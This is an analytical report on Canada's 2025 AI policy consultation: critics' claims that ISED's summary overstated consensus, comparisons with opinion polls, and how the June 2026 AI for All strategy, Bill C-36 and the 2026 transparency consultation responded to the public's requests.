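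Geist compared only the expert reports with their summary, so his findings don't directly test how ISED treated the public's answers. His charge fits ISED's findings on the public less well, because ISED openly described a division there. Attard-Frost nevertheless accused the whole document of "false consensus", arguing that ISED put calls for robust regulation next to calls for streamlining without indicating how common each was or how it would choose between them. The document's conclusion supports this accusation, because ISED left out the division there and wrote of "general consensus" on public trust and of opinion that "was clear" on scaling companies.

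Scassa noticed something similar about regulation. She found calls for it throughout the findings, including "meaningful regulation", "strict regulation, penalties for non-compliance" and "strict liability laws". In the conclusion she found only "regulatory clarity" and streamlined frameworks, plus a consensus that trust depends on things like certification standards, audits and AI literacy. She argued that without a legal framework, those tools amount to soft law and self-regulation. She called the consensus "rather convenient" because it matched the direction the government was probably already taking.

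She is mostly right, but the conclusion does mention strict liability laws, in a sentence about security, and ISED listed "risk-based regulation" among the key themes in its introduction. The conclusion leaves out the scepticism about generative AI and the creators' demand for consent, and it reduces the worry about environmental harm to a preference for renewable energy. On its web page about the results, ISED did briefly mention creators and environmental impacts, but not the scepticism about generative AI or the division among respondents.

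Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in the 2018 consultations on Canada's digital charter, saw less of a problem. She told BetaKit that reports like this are meant to give "a flavour of what the discussion was and a flavour of the policy direction", and that ISED's level of detail did not surprise her.

That seems a fair description of how governments usually write these reports, and it answers some of the complaints about missing detail. But ISED's software had, unusually, already labelled the responses by theme, question and sentiment, so ISED could have published a table of counts with little extra work. With even rough counts and a warning about errors, readers could have seen whether 300 or 3,000 people were sceptical of generative AI. Piovesan's point also doesn't explain why the conclusion is milder than the findings a few pages earlier.

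It's unclear whether the softening came from the models or the people. Scassa observed that humans put a spin on things all the time without AI.

### Why the answers can't measure public opinion

Even a perfect count of the answers would describe only the people who chose to respond. As an invented example, suppose 60% of Canadians are wary of AI and 40% are enthusiastic, but the enthusiasts are three times as likely to fill out a government survey. Two-thirds of the participants would then be enthusiasts, whether 1,000 people took part or 11,300.

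It isn't clear whether the respondents leaned for or against AI. People in information technology made up 35% of those who named a sector, and the boycott kept some critics away. But 15% came from arts, entertainment and recreation, where many people have reason to be angry about AI.

Polls are a better guide to public opinion, though an imperfect one. An August 2025 Leger poll found that 85% of respondents wanted governments to regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use, according to a Canadian Press story carried by CJME. BetaKit reported that a 2025 Abacus Data poll found that 61% of Canadians saw AI as a threat to jobs, privacy and social stability, and that 52% did not trust the federal government to oversee it in a way that protects the public.

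The most useful comparison is a North Poll Strategies survey of 1,687 Canadians, held online from 1 to 7 November 2025, just after the consultation closed. It made people choose between two approaches. 60% preferred a government that is sceptical of AI and tries to prevent harm, and 40% preferred one that supports AI and makes sure the economy benefits. North Poll also asked what Solomon should treat as a top or very high priority:

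- 60% chose legislation to ensure that new AI is used ethically and safely.
- 34% chose making government more efficient.
- 28% chose attracting investment for AI research.
- 24% chose removing regulation so that Canadian companies can compete with American ones.

The Canadian Research Insights Council, the polling industry's professional body, says online surveys like these can't have a margin of error because they don't sample the population at random. Forcing people to choose between safety and growth also hides how many want both, as many of ISED's respondents apparently did.

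Alex Kohut, who founded North Poll, doubted that the consultation had reached ordinary people. He expected most answers to come from stakeholders and people in the industry, filling out the form during office hours. That seems to conflict with the 83% of respondents who said they were writing as individuals, though some of them surely work in the industry. Like Thériault, he worried that people had used AI to write their answers, and he described the result as "a robot telling a robot what to do for the policy". He also said that the open-ended questions were required and had probably made some people give up, but every question was optional.

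North Poll respondents leaned more clearly toward caution than BetaKit's near tie between growth and ethical harms would suggest. This may be because ISED mostly asked how to expand AI, while North Poll asked whether that should be the priority. The demand for rules is the finding least likely to come from the consultation's design, since respondents asked for rules despite the slant of the questions, and majorities in the Leger and North Poll surveys also wanted them.

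## What the June 2026 strategy took from the consultation

Carney launched AI for All at Toronto General Hospital on 4 June 2026, about five months after Solomon's original deadline. According to Solomon, AI had gone through the public's submissions in eight days, so reading them can't explain much of the delay.

ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* is about 50 pages long and deals with the consultation in one passage of Solomon's opening message. He mentioned "more than 11,000 submissions", the Task Force, and the Indigenous leaders and arts, labour and environmental groups the government had heard from. He wrote that the strategy "reflects their voices, their concerns, and their ambitions".

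Solomon also called the strategy "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". That is hard to reconcile with ISED's own summary, which described respondents as divided between optimism and scepticism. Carney used almost the same words in his launch speech (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*), but he presented the approach as the government's and didn't mention the consultation.

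Apart from the number of submissions, AI for All cites no result from the consultation. ISED wrote that 34% of Canadians think AI is good for society and 36% think it is harmful, without naming a source. The sentence follows several findings from a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, so readers will probably assume these figures come from that study too. The consultation used open-ended questions and didn't ask whether AI was good or bad for society, so the figures almost certainly come from a poll, which ISED should have named.

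### How the requests fared

The table compares eight of the main requests and worries in ISED's February summary with the text of AI for All.

| Request or worry | Result | What AI for All contains |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Partly funded | A national literacy initiative with no stated budget; $30 million for digital skills training for children and teachers |
| Canadian-controlled computing | Funded | $700 million more to give smaller companies affordable computing power; a public supercomputer with no stated cost |
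| Privacy | Promise | A new consumer privacy law |
| Certification and independent audits | Promise on certification, nothing on audits | A "Trusted AI" certification program; $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, partly to evaluate models |
| Liability law | Nothing | No mention |
| Creators' consent and pay | Nothing | $50 million to help creators use AI |
| Environmental limits | Promise of standards, no limits | Clean energy and environmental standards for new data centres |
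| Protection of jobs | Promise of new jobs and training | Up to 90,000 jobs and placements, mainly for young people |

On literacy, ISED plans to reach a million students entering college or university and to train more than 3,000 teachers. It also named public libraries as "natural partners". The Ontario library federation had coached its directors through the consultation survey.

The survey asked how much computing capacity Canada needs under its own control, but ISED gave no figure for this in the strategy. Citing unnamed "analysis", it estimated instead that commercial users would need data centres drawing 5.5 gigawatts of electrical power by 2030. Large foreign cloud companies would supply much of that capacity. Partnerships that the government was still finalizing would provide 850 megawatts by 2030, about 15% of the 5.5 gigawatts.

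ISED didn't specify who would run the checks for its certification program or whether companies would have to take part. The Safety Institute's evaluations should be useful, but testing some models is a weaker measure than requiring companies to undergo outside audits.

Most of the strategy's material on the environment is in a text box about Canada's advantages for building data centres, such as its cold climate and a grid that gets more than 83% of its electricity from renewable and low-emission sources. ISED promised "robust environmental standards" there, but none of the actions it listed would create them, and it set no limit on energy or water use.

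The government responded to fears of job loss mostly by promising new jobs. ISED predicted "up to" 250,000 jobs from AI adoption in one place and "over" 250,000 in another, and Carney changed the "up to 90,000" jobs and placements to "over 90,000". For mid-career workers, ISED promised to assess existing training and expand employer-led programs. It called its approach "pro-worker", meaning that technology should help people do their jobs instead of replacing them, but it proposed no rule to stop employers from replacing workers with technology.

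The strategy came closer to meeting business requests. Respondents had suggested a sovereign wealth fund with a venture capital arm, and the government promised a similar fund, the $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which can buy stakes in AI companies, possibly with help from a separate sovereign wealth fund. ISED also promised to make the government an early customer for Canadian companies. It did not respond to the many people who had warned of an AI bubble.

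The dollar figures attached to the strategy's listed actions total about $2.9 billion, excluding money from the 2025 budget. Roughly four-fifths of this is for adopting AI, expanding computing and growing companies, while the Safety Institute's $50 million is less than 2%. The comparison is a little unfair to the safety measures, because many of them are laws, which cost the government much less than subsidies.

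The strategy treats scepticism mainly as an obstacle to adoption. ISED wrote that "low literacy and low trust are the binding constraints", and it wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%. It noted that 78% of firms not using AI don't see how it would benefit what they sell, and called this "a translation problem", though some of those firms may be right. ISED also wrote that literacy should help people decide for themselves where AI belongs in their lives, which allows for them deciding not to use it.

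### Copyright

The word "copyright" does not appear in AI for All. Respondents had asked for fair pay and opt-in consent, but ISED offered a $50 million Creative Technology Program to support creators "in using AI on their own terms". An illustrator who wants to stop a company from training a model on her drawings would instead get help using AI in her own work.

In the strategy, ISED treats intellectual property as something Canadian companies should own, protect and keep in the country. ISED also promises tools to protect Indigenous cultural expression, but doesn't explain whether they would restrict the use of Indigenous works as training data.

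The government took up copyright seven weeks later, in ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a discussion paper for its next consultation. ISED pointed out that the Copyright Act already protects creators, with some exceptions. It acknowledged that creators want to know whether companies have trained models on their work, so they can sell licences or enforce their rights. But it also wanted to protect companies' confidential information.

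Disclosure would help, since it's difficult to sue over copying you don't know about. But it would not establish that the copying was illegal or entitle anyone to payment. None of the paper's questions mentions copyright, though one mentions "input transparency" in brackets.

### Bill C-36

Eleven days after the launch, Solomon introduced Bill C-36, which would replace the privacy rules for businesses in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). The bill would establish a fundamental right to privacy, as ISED had promised, and require companies to be more open about how automated systems use personal information to make significant decisions. Penalties could reach $10 million or 3% of global revenue, according to *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026).

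Bill C-36 does not include the general AI law that some respondents wanted. *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*, a bulletin from the law firm Gowling WLG, noted that the bill contains nothing like AIDA, the AI act that died in 2025. The bill would also move oversight of businesses from the Privacy Commissioner to a new commissioner. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada was one of the more prominent participants in the consultation and sent Solomon its submission on the last day.

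C-36 made no progress over the summer. In late August it was at second reading in the House of Commons, and MPs had not begun to debate it, according to the Parliament of Canada (2026). On 19 September Rijo reported that the fall session would decide its fate.

Other promised protections are in separate bills. C-34 would regulate social media and chatbots, and by July Parliament had passed laws on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated election misinformation, as ISED noted in its discussion paper.

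### Why a match doesn't prove influence

Several commitments that match the public's requests predate the consultation. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), another law firm bulletin, called the privacy bill the third attempt in six years, after bills from 2020 and 2022 died. In 2024, Ottawa had already set aside $2 billion for computing. Carney's policy on sovereign technology follows the government's Defence Industrial Strategy. The policy is to build in Canada if possible, then partner with allies, and buy abroad only as a last resort.

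The strategy's broad themes also predate the consultation. Adoption, trust and sovereignty were among Solomon's four stated priorities when OpenMedia surveyed its supporters in August 2025. The three guiding values of AI for All are trust, opportunity and sovereignty, and ISED's diagram links them with the word "adoption".

Some of the strategy's funding can't have been a response to the consultation answers. ISED's list of the strategy's measures includes $159 million to protect companies' intellectual property and $1.75 billion to stimulate venture capital. Both come from the 2025 budget, which the government tabled four days after the survey closed and more than a month before ISED finished processing the responses.

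Requests that fitted existing policy, such as computing power and privacy reform, tended to succeed. The strategy adopted neither strict liability nor consent for creators, which would have put new costs on AI companies. One would expect this result if the answers had changed very little, but it could also have come about if officials had read every answer with an open mind and rejected some requests, or if public support had persuaded ministers to keep a measure they might otherwise have dropped.

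The consultation is more likely to have influenced the certification program, because respondents asked for certification and it was not one of Solomon's four stated priorities. But a Task Force member or an official could have suggested it.

Dated drafts of the strategy would be the best evidence of the consultation's influence. If a draft from September 2025 had no certification program, and a draft from March 2026 had one with a note citing the survey responses, the case for influence would be strong. ISED could also have published a response to each major request, saying whether it accepted the request and why. This would have been especially useful to the people it turned down. The list of participants that MPs ordered can't show whether the consultation influenced the strategy, because it would only identify who took part.

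### The 2026 consultation on transparency

ISED's next AI consultation, on transparency, was better designed in several ways. It ran from 23 July to 23 September 2026, or 63 days compared with 31 in 2025, although much of that was over the summer holidays. ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) lists five areas:

- Identifying content made by AI.
- Letting people know when they are dealing with an AI system.
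- Providing clear information about how companies develop AI systems, and what those systems can and can't do.
- Tracking serious incidents.
- Tracking AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as shopping or sending email for a user.

In 2025, ISED gave respondents short prompts in brackets. The new discussion paper explains each problem and what companies and other governments are doing about it before asking for opinions. One of its examples is a Toronto man who tried to sell his car back to a dealership in May 2026. A chatbot called Quinn offered him $27,162.79 by text message. A sales consultant then called to withdraw the offer and told him that Quinn was a chatbot. The dealership honoured the price after he went to the media. Someone who had never thought about AI disclosure could form a useful opinion on it after reading this, though the full paper is long and again favours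 people with time to spare.

The paper has 24 questions, almost as many as the 2025 survey, but its questions are more open to a negative answer. ISED asked whether existing laws and business practices are sufficient, when people don't need to know that they are dealing with AI, and where government action would be premature. It also wrote that the strategy's commitment to work on transparency "does not predetermine the outcomes".

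Many of the questions have several parts. One about incidents, for example, covers who can best provide information, who should collect it and what they should do with it. An answer that addresses only one part will be harder for a person or a language model to classify.

The subject is also much narrower. As in 2025, someone who wants to ban a use of AI has to go beyond the questions to say so. Respondents had raised liability in the earlier survey, and ISED's main concern about it was that companies may hide incidents to avoid being sued. It described how aviation encourages reporting by shielding participants from most liability, which is nearly the opposite of the strict liability some respondents wanted. It also mentioned a 2024 European Union directive that extends product liability to AI software.

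ISED used the 2025 answers more specifically here than in AI for All. It cited them, along with polls, as evidence that Canadians worry about privacy, job losses, false information and the environmental footprint of AI. It also wrongly reported "more than 11,300 responses"; that was the number of participants.

People could again answer anonymously, so the Bloc MPs' complaint about unidentified participants still applies. ISED told respondents to leave out personal information, which should reduce the risk of identification that Attard-Frost saw in the 2025 data. It also warned that it might use AI tools to process the feedback, depending on the volume, but it did not name the tools or mention a way to opt out. It promised to publish a "What We Heard" report, without giving a date or committing to include counts of the answers.
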